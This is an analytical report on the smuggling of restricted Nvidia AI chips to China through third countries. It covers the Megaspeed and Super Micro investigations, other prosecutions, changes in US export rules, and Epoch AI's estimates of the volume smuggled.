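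Chinese regulators also resisted imports of the H200. In December 2025 China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and what for. Two people who attended said the regulators were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Under such limits, a company might have had to buy from Huawei or Cambricon before it could import from Nvidia. Business Today reports that China first allowed H200 sales in the May to July quarter of 2026, which helps to explain why approved buyers had received nothing by May.

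A Chinese company could thus hold an American licence for an H200 and still be unable to import it, while a dealer in Shenzhen could resell a smuggled one without committing a crime. The effect on smuggling is uncertain. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted its H20 restriction, and Epoch AI says it is unclear whether demand recovered when China later blocked the chip.

### Renting chips outside China

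For years BIS advised that a company selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether this covered chips that another company owned and rented out. Data centre companies in Southeast Asia assumed it did not cover them, and built a large business renting to Chinese customers. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described such rental as generally permitted if neither the customer nor the use was restricted.

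The rules on ownership were stricter. If a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, an exporter needs a licence to sell it restricted chips anywhere in the world. The Biden administration's framework on AI chips had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements, exporters became unsure whether this one still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it had applied all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). BIS let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

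In November 2026 BIS limited how much computing power a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS also said it interprets the 2023 rule as having required exporters to get a licence whenever a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Under that interpretation, a company that supplied chips without a licence to a Malaysian data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer has been breaking the law, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

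Lawyers have doubts about this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have a reasonable defence, but BIS is urging those that broke the 2023 rule, under its current reading, to report themselves.

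### Parts obtained by deception

A Chinese chip can also contain foreign parts that someone obtained illegally, such as the TSMC dies that other companies ordered for Huawei. The company that concealed the real customer broke US export rules, and a supplier that knew about the concealment or had strong reason to suspect it would have broken them too. In a December 2025 letter, Moolenaar said that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had illegally procured from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. His description fits the Taiwanese dies better than the Korean memory, because Chinese companies bought most of that memory before US restrictions on it took effect. Estimates of smuggled chips leave out these parts because the finished accelerators count as Huawei's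 own.

### Megaspeed and its 50,000 missing chips

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the largest case in which investigators are still working out which route the chips took. Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, Bloomberg found that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

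Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 accelerators. The other 50,000, or 37 per cent, are unaccounted for. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips were B200s, which would make all 50,000 worth about $1.7 billion and their combined computing power about 111,000 H100e. But its range for the number diverted starts at zero. The missing chips could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, or Megaspeed could have sold them to another company in the region.

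Megaspeed's customers include Alibaba. Renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba could have been lawful, at least as most companies then understood the rules, but moving Blackwells to China without a licence was always illegal. Even for chips that stayed in Malaysia, the arrangement could have been unlawful if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company or, as BIS now reads the rules, if Alibaba was the chips' real buyer or main user.

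### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It was founded in September 2015 as 7Road International, according to company records cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In March 2023 it took its present name, and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. In November 2023 a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed.

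These records do not show who ultimately owns Swiftdata. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed had a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but Nvidia had denied in October 2025 that Megaspeed had any such ties. The licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a company's Chinese past or a Chinese shareholder would not necessarily trigger it.

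Singapore's police also ran into the question of who controlled Megaspeed. They concluded that Alice Huang had given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

### The Alibaba contracts and the Shanghai data centre

On 1 December 2026 Reuters published an investigation based on 110 contracts, orders, advance payments and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025. These documents cover $13.3 billion of business in restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026). That is nearly three times the value of Megaspeed's known imports, perhaps because some orders were never delivered or several documents concern the same equipment.

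One document records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. The deposit is linked to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Another document is an order for 440 Blackwell systems totaling $1.52 billion. Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems were alike and Apex paid the deposit, it put up the full price of the hardware. That would strengthen the case for treating Alibaba as the buyer, although a customer might also prepay for a long rental. The documents do not prove that anyone shipped the equipment to China or that Chinese companies used it remotely. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

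There is firmer evidence that Blackwells reached China, but it does not show that Megaspeed sent them. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao used a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan from a Shanghai bank. Bloomberg traced the serial number in the bank's filing to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack. Shanghai Shuoyao evidently did not expect trouble from the Chinese authorities for listing a restricted American product in a filing to regulators.

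Shanghai Shuoyao says it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and their relationship was ordinary business. Megaspeed also showed investors computer-generated images of the data centre in 2024, without saying it was in China. These links make Megaspeed an obvious possible source of the rack, but Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted any chips to the site.

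### Two years of investigation

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments gave this timeline in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 but announced no charges, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

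Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The departments did not explain why, and the decision is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's public defence of the company four months later. Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, an American server maker, so a ban on direct sales by Nvidia would not by itself have cut off its supply.

Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Such declarations would be an offence under Singaporean law regardless of US rules. The authorities found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations, partly because they received limited information from the United States and other countries. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

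Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips and check its compliance. An independent count could settle whether the 50,000 missing chips are in Southeast Asia, provided the firm can see the hardware and publishes its findings.

The case became a political issue in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless. The reports matter to the investigation because Nvidia supplied the chips and much of the evidence about where they were. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

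### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. It also listed Swiftdata, three Malaysian companies and one Thai company connected with Megaspeed, and Alibaba's Apex. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that they had diverted anything.

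The decision came about two years after the investigation began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed the Commerce Department for the delay and asked whether Nvidia knew its customer. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as careful not to upset China, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

McGuire then questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. When BIS previously listed Chinese companies over access to AI chips, it added Footnote 4, which extends the restriction to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It left the footnote out this time, so the listing might not cover most of Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS rejected the criticism and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

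BIS seems to be right about the most powerful chips, because the foreign direct product rule for AI chips already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The listing also goes somewhat further than the licence requirement that BIS had just introduced for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Officials consider each application under that requirement on its merits, but by default they refuse applications to supply a company on the Entity List. McGuire's objection is more convincing for less powerful AI chips, networking parts and other foreign-made equipment, some of which Megaspeed may still be able to buy.

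By then the company had already lost some of its business. In February 2026, a data centre operator owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital told its lenders that another customer had taken over all 68.4 megawatts it had reserved for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). The Entity List does not require Megaspeed to give up the chips it already owns. Malaysia's trade ministry may have more influence over those chips, because it has said it will advise the country's data centres not to provide space or services to any of the seven listed companies.

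## How restricted chips reach China through third countries

While the Megaspeed investigation continues, prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have charged people over other schemes to move Nvidia chips to China. Their court papers describe the methods step by step. At least two defendants have pleaded guilty, but many charges are still unproven.

### The ordinary chain of sale

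Nvidia sells mainly to established partners, including server makers such as Super Micro and Lenovo. Its data centre chips often come on a baseboard, a circuit board that connects up to eight of them. The server maker builds the baseboard into a server and sells the server to a data centre operator, directly or through a distributor.

Sellers are supposed to check where restricted chips will end up. The buyer certifies in writing who will use the servers and that the servers will not go to China. The server maker's compliance staff review the order and may visit the data centre to see whether the servers would fit. Nvidia sometimes checks the final user as well.

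Diversion usually begins after the server maker sells to a buyer who is not the real customer. Nvidia may never deal with that buyer. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that perfect checks by Nvidia would not help if the server maker failed to do its own. Some cases start earlier in the supply chain, and prosecutors have accused people at a distributor, a server maker and Nvidia of helping.

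The schemes in the court records go roughly as follows, though few of them used every step:

1. A broker with customers in China finds or sets up a company elsewhere that can plausibly buy servers.
2. The company places an order and names a user outside China. The money comes from China through intermediaries.
3. The seller ships the servers to a country for which US exporters need no licence, or to an address inside the United States.
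4. Workers cover the labels or move the servers into plain boxes, and the shipping papers describe them as something else.
5. A freight company takes them to China, often through Hong Kong.
6. If the seller or the US government asks to see the servers, the buyer puts on a show for the inspectors.

### Buyers that exist mainly on paper

According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the two owners of Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in a property deal. The owners and two other people allegedly exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. One of the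 four defendants owned the Alabama company that supplied chips to the group. The indictment describes that company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products, according to Fortune (2025).

Hao Global, a company near Houston, had been inactive for almost ten years when its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, began buying Nvidia chips through it in October 2024. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that it operated from a vacant office suite and used a fake address. Lenovo still agreed to sell it about $160 million of chips. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances. A front company inside the United States can buy chips without an export licence because the sale is domestic.

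Another group used the names of real or supposed companies in Thailand, without success. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, that a man from Atlanta placed with a California hardware company in October 2023. Six hundred of the servers contained a restricted chip. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

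The seller then began a compliance review, and he asked the seller to add two partners to the emails. The seller noticed that one partner's company was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. In February the chipmaker could not verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company, also failed.

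Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026. One of them had drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China and said the trade made millions of dollars in profit per order. Another told him to remove the mention of China because it would draw the US government's attention.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

Prosecutors allege a much larger scheme inside Super Micro. In March 2026 they charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

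The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

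Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. The Department of Justice gives no figure for the other months, so the total that reached China could be much lower than $2.5 billion. If each server cost $300,000 to $500,000 and held eight chips, $510 million would have bought roughly 1,000 to 1,700 servers, with 8,000 to 14,000 chips in total.

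As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

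The defendants also allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If all were dummies and each stood in for an eight-chip server, almost 17,000 chips had gone to China by then.

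The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for it the day before. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them onto the dummies and packed the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

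A dummy server can pass an inspection only if nobody switches it on. Servers in a working data centre would be running, but servers in a warehouse are normally off, so counting them there is weak evidence that they are real. Nvidia's latest account of Megaspeed has the same problem. Nvidia says it later found the missing hardware in separate warehouses, but it declined to say how many servers it saw or when anyone would install them.

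Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is still at large. Sun's plea and the camera footage make the account of the dummy servers hard to dispute, but do not establish what Liaw knew.

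Super Micro says it was a victim. In August it announced that an independent investigation had found its current senior managers did not know of the scheme, according to 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that the FBI recently interviewed a person familiar with the company about its top executives.

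Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1 or its Chinese customers. Press reports describe Company-1 as a Thai firm that supplied Alibaba, but Alibaba denies receiving the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

### Operation Gatekeeper

US authorities won their first convictions for diverting AI chips through an investigation they call Operation Gatekeeper. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, so this scheme is better established than most.

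In October 2024 Hsu placed his first order, buying 60 baseboards of H100s from Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the chips in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, with papers describing them as "Computer Servers".

The next buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. The 300 baseboards Hsu ordered for it cost $55.6 million and held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. He told Lenovo they were for an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025 BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta.

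Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, workers there replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for "Sandkyan", a company that does not exist. Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in New York, allegedly directed them through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Investigators found five shipments that had gone through these warehouses. The smugglers declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China.

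The network collapsed because agents received a tip in early May 2025 that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited and watched workers change the labels, and agents removed the chips the next day. The smugglers thought the chips had been stolen. A person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom but wanted the goods inspected first.

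Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, allegedly organised the inspection. His team compared the relabelled chips with photographs of the originals and was satisfied. Someone then wired the $1 million to a US government-controlled account. When the smugglers came back with three lorries the next day, agents detained the chips permanently. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

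### How many of Hao Global's chips arrived

News reports often describe this case as the smuggling of $160 million worth of chips. CyberScoop, for example, reported that Hao Global sold chips worth that much to Chinese businesses. But $160.8 million is the price of all the chips that Hsu agreed to buy, about 7,000 of them, and he paid for only a third. At the same average price of about $23,000 a chip, the amounts compare as follows:

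| Stage | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | $160.8 million | about 7,000 |
| Paid for | $53 million | about 2,300 |
| Reached China, by prosecutors' estimate | about $50 million | about 2,200 |
| Reached China, by Epoch AI's count | about $41 million | 1,776 |

Prosecutors gave the value of the chips that arrived, while Epoch AI counts the chips themselves, so part of the difference may come from the prices used. By either figure, about a quarter to a third of the chips in the headline total arrived.

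The US attorney in Houston said investigators had kept about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu had not paid for about $108 million of his orders, so most of those chips were probably future deliveries that Lenovo still held or had not yet obtained. The chips that agents seized were worth much less.

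Authorities seized more than $30 million worth of chips in New Jersey. If $50 million of the $53 million that Hsu spent bought chips that reached China, most of the chips seized in New Jersey must have come from someone else. At least some did, because a seller in Massachusetts had twice sent pallets to the same warehouse. Adding the seizures to the Hao Global chips that reached China would therefore combine different supply lines. The $50 million that the Department of Justice says it seized in the whole operation includes cash as well as chips.

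### Taiwan's 130 servers

The Taiwanese case involves newer chips than Hao Global's. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people over 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers went to China. The coast guard seized the other 56 in May. If each server held eight chips, the 74 servers held 592 B300s, with the computing power of about 2,000 H100s. That is close to the computing power Hao Global delivered, with roughly a quarter to a third as many chips.

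Feihu Technology, a Taiwanese company, bought the servers, supposedly for a local data centre. In September 2025 Nvidia and Super Micro sent people to inspect the site. Feihu had presented a price quotation from the data centre as if it were a lease, and the space was too small for 130 servers, according to 董. Prosecutors say an Nvidia manager knew this, hid it from Nvidia's reviewers and asked the company to speed up the sale before the reviewers had finished.

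The servers came in three batches. After the first two machines arrived, the original customer could not pay, and an intermediary introduced Feihu to two buyers in mainland China. By this account, Feihu may not have intended the servers for China at first. But prosecutors also say that Feihu lacked the money for the purchase, that a Chinese entity paid, and that the Nvidia manager concealed this.

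The suspects planned to send the last 56 servers through Japan. Taiwanese customs required a permit to export strategic technology, and a mistake in the false application helped expose the scheme. Taiwan had not yet adopted the US restrictions, so prosecutors charged the defendants with forgery and breach of trust. The prosecutors are seeking the maximum five-year prison sentence for the Nvidia manager, whom they call the "core figure".

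Nvidia says it investigated and found no sign that its employee knew of any diversion. It also complained about the charges to Taiwanese political officials, who replied that they had no role in the case, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Another defendant, a project manager at the data centre, denies wrongdoing. He told the court that his company was like a landlord and that customers often move their servers.

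The dispute is partly about what should make a seller suspicious. When asked about earlier sales to companies without enough data centre space, Nvidia said that a start-up's growth plans in a friendly country were an opportunity for America and no cause for alarm. New operators order chips before their buildings are ready, so a lack of space proves little by itself, but it is much harder to believe that a buyer is a growing business if it also lacks the money to pay.

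### The part each country plays

Malaysia appears in more of these cases than any other transit country. It has a large data centre industry, so an order for hundreds of servers looks normal there, and for most of the period US exporters could ship to it without a licence. Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. His paperwork named users in those two countries, but freight companies then took the servers on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

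One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers with H100s, at about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. At about $281,000 per server, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers, or about 8,500 chips at eight per server, though some of Lui's servers contained the older A100. Prosecutors also say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid his firm more than $176 million in 2024.

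The company that buys the chips is more often based in Singapore. In February 2025 Singapore's authorities charged Li Ming, a Chinese national, and others with fraud. Li allegedly told an American supplier that servers were for his Singapore company, Luxuriate Your Life, and then sent them to Malaysia and on to a place that prosecutors have not named. The alleged crime is lying to the supplier, so prosecutors do not have to prove the servers reached China. Li is on bail, and the case continues.

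Hindustan Times' *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling Nvidia chips to China*, another reprint from the Wall Street Journal, cites unnamed people who say Li was also deeply involved in Megaspeed, which the charges do not mention. Singapore is also an air hub, and Hao Global's first shipment passed through it on the way to Hong Kong.

Smugglers mostly use Thailand as a source of names for their paperwork. Hsu invented a Thai user for his second order, and the group that tried to buy 750 servers listed Thai companies on its forms. The servers did not reach Thailand in either case. But the Janford group allegedly sent chips through the country, and if the press reports about Company-1 are right, a Thai firm bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro.

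Super Micro has facilities in Taiwan, and prosecutors allege that its servers passed through them on the way to Company-1. The people accused in the two Super Micro cases include staff of its Taiwan office and an Nvidia manager, who could influence whether a sale went ahead. By contrast, a smuggler who relies on a front company in Malaysia or Singapore has to deceive people in those positions.

Hong Kong is usually the last stop before the mainland. US rules require a licence for restricted chips sent there, as they do for the rest of China, so smugglers shipping from the United States cannot openly declare it as the destination. They can send the chips to Singapore first, then book a separate flight to Hong Kong. Hong Kong companies also helped organise and pay for the trade. One of them, Fortune Global, ordered chips from Hsu, wired him $1.5 million towards the deposit and later tried to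 buy back the chips it believed thieves had stolen.

Trade records show smaller deals. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one of Lui's H100 servers. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro group sent 38 times that total in three weeks.

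C4ADS could count only shipments whose records named the chips, so it would have missed Hsu's "Computer Servers" and the "adapters" from New Jersey. The 50 shipments it did count therefore probably came from traders who were careless or felt safe. They show that the trade also runs through Vietnam and India, which don't appear in any of the main cases.

### Where the cases stand

| Case | Amount | Route | Latest known status |
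|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang at large |
| Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper | $160.8 million agreed, about $50 million arrived | United States, Singapore, Hong Kong; later shipments through Canada | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
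| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s allegedly exported | United States, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Thai orders | $170 million for the first order, neither completed | United States to Thailand (planned) | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Lui | More than $300 million | United States, Malaysia and Singapore, China | Arrested in October 2026 |
| Taiwan's B300 servers | 130 servers, 74 allegedly sent to China | Taiwan to China, with Japan planned for the last 56 | Nine people charged in August 2026, pre-trial hearings under way |
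| Singapore fraud case | – | Singapore, Malaysia, unnamed third place | Charged in February 2025, Li on bail |

Several of these schemes came to light through a tip or a mistake. Someone told agents about the New Jersey warehouse, a suspect in Taiwan botched a permit application, and the man behind the Thai orders copied the wrong people into an email. Smugglers who made no such mistakes may still be in business, so the prosecutions are a poor guide to how common the trade is or which routes work best.

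Lui could face up to 50 years in prison, according to Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026), and the main charge against Liaw carries up to 20. Actual sentences can be far shorter. In June, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China illegally, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

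## How many chips have been smuggled

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved chips with the combined computing power of several hundred thousand H100s into China. Epoch AI's central estimate, from April 2026, is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the trade is undetected.

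American chip companies could learn more about smuggling than they do. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so it has little reason to find out where its chips end up, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The paper is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that wants stricter enforcement.

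Analysts start from the smuggling they can see and estimate how much they are missing. Indictments and press investigations reveal diversion from the legal supply chain, and journalists have also found dealers reselling the chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so estimates based on either stage should be about the same.

Epoch AI calculates both with Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, works out the total and repeats this many times. Half of the resulting totals are above the median, and the 90 per cent range leaves out the highest 5 per cent and the lowest 5 per cent.

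### Scaling up from the known cases

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Three sellers in press reports | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Five smaller cases | 3,800 | 3,500 |
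| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Aperia is a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation. Epoch AI's entries for Aperia and Li Ming both work out to exactly $25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI probably inferred the number of chips from the value of the servers.

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It also assumes that anywhere from half to all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers went to China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

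Epoch AI then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Its median estimate of this rate is about 25 per cent, which implies about three undetected chips for every chip in a known case. It based this figure on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it estimates at 25 and 33 per cent. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

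Dividing 282,000 by 25 per cent gives 1.13 million, more than twice the 530,000 that Epoch AI reports as its diversion median. The discounts explain most of the difference. With the midpoint of each range, the known cases come to:

- Super Micro: 0.75 × 141,000 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 0.5 × 111,000 ≈ 55,000
- All other cases: about 30,000

These add up to 191,000, and the 80 per cent accuracy assumption reduces them to about 153,000. Dividing that by 25 per cent gives about 610,000. The remaining difference probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases, for which Epoch AI gives no figures, and from the simulation. The median of many random results can differ from the result of using each input's middle value.

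Epoch AI also describes the detection rate in two ways. The main text of its article gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent and a median of 25 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent and a median of 24.5 per cent. The note is more consistent, because 24.5 per cent is the geometric midpoint of its range:

√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.245

The geometric midpoint of 10 to 80 per cent is 28 per cent. Dividing 153,000 by 28 per cent gives about 540,000, which is closer to the published median, so this arithmetic cannot establish which range the model used. The choice of range mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

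| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 33% | 850,000 | 460,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, almost the same as the range in the last column. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could therefore explain nearly all of the width of Epoch AI's range.

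The true rate could be higher or lower than 25 per cent. A scheme involving thousands of servers is harder to hide than a small one because it needs warehouses, freight companies and dozens of people. If investigators have found most of the large schemes, multiplying the Super Micro and Megaspeed figures by four gives far too high a total. But other investigations may still be secret, since a long time passed between BIS's hold on the Super Micro shipments and the indictment. Greg Lui's arrest in October 2026 revealed alleged shipments worth more than $300 million from 2023 and 2024 that are missing from Epoch AI's list.

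### The market inside China

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

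The Information found larger operations. Its reporters interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks, and each network gave evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million, according to policy analyst Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000 chips.

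By mid-2025 the market had shifted to Blackwells. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips entered China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US1 billion entered China despite US curbs* says the evidence included sales contracts and company filings. Dealers also offered ready-built racks, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, with just over half of the chips being B200s. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million.

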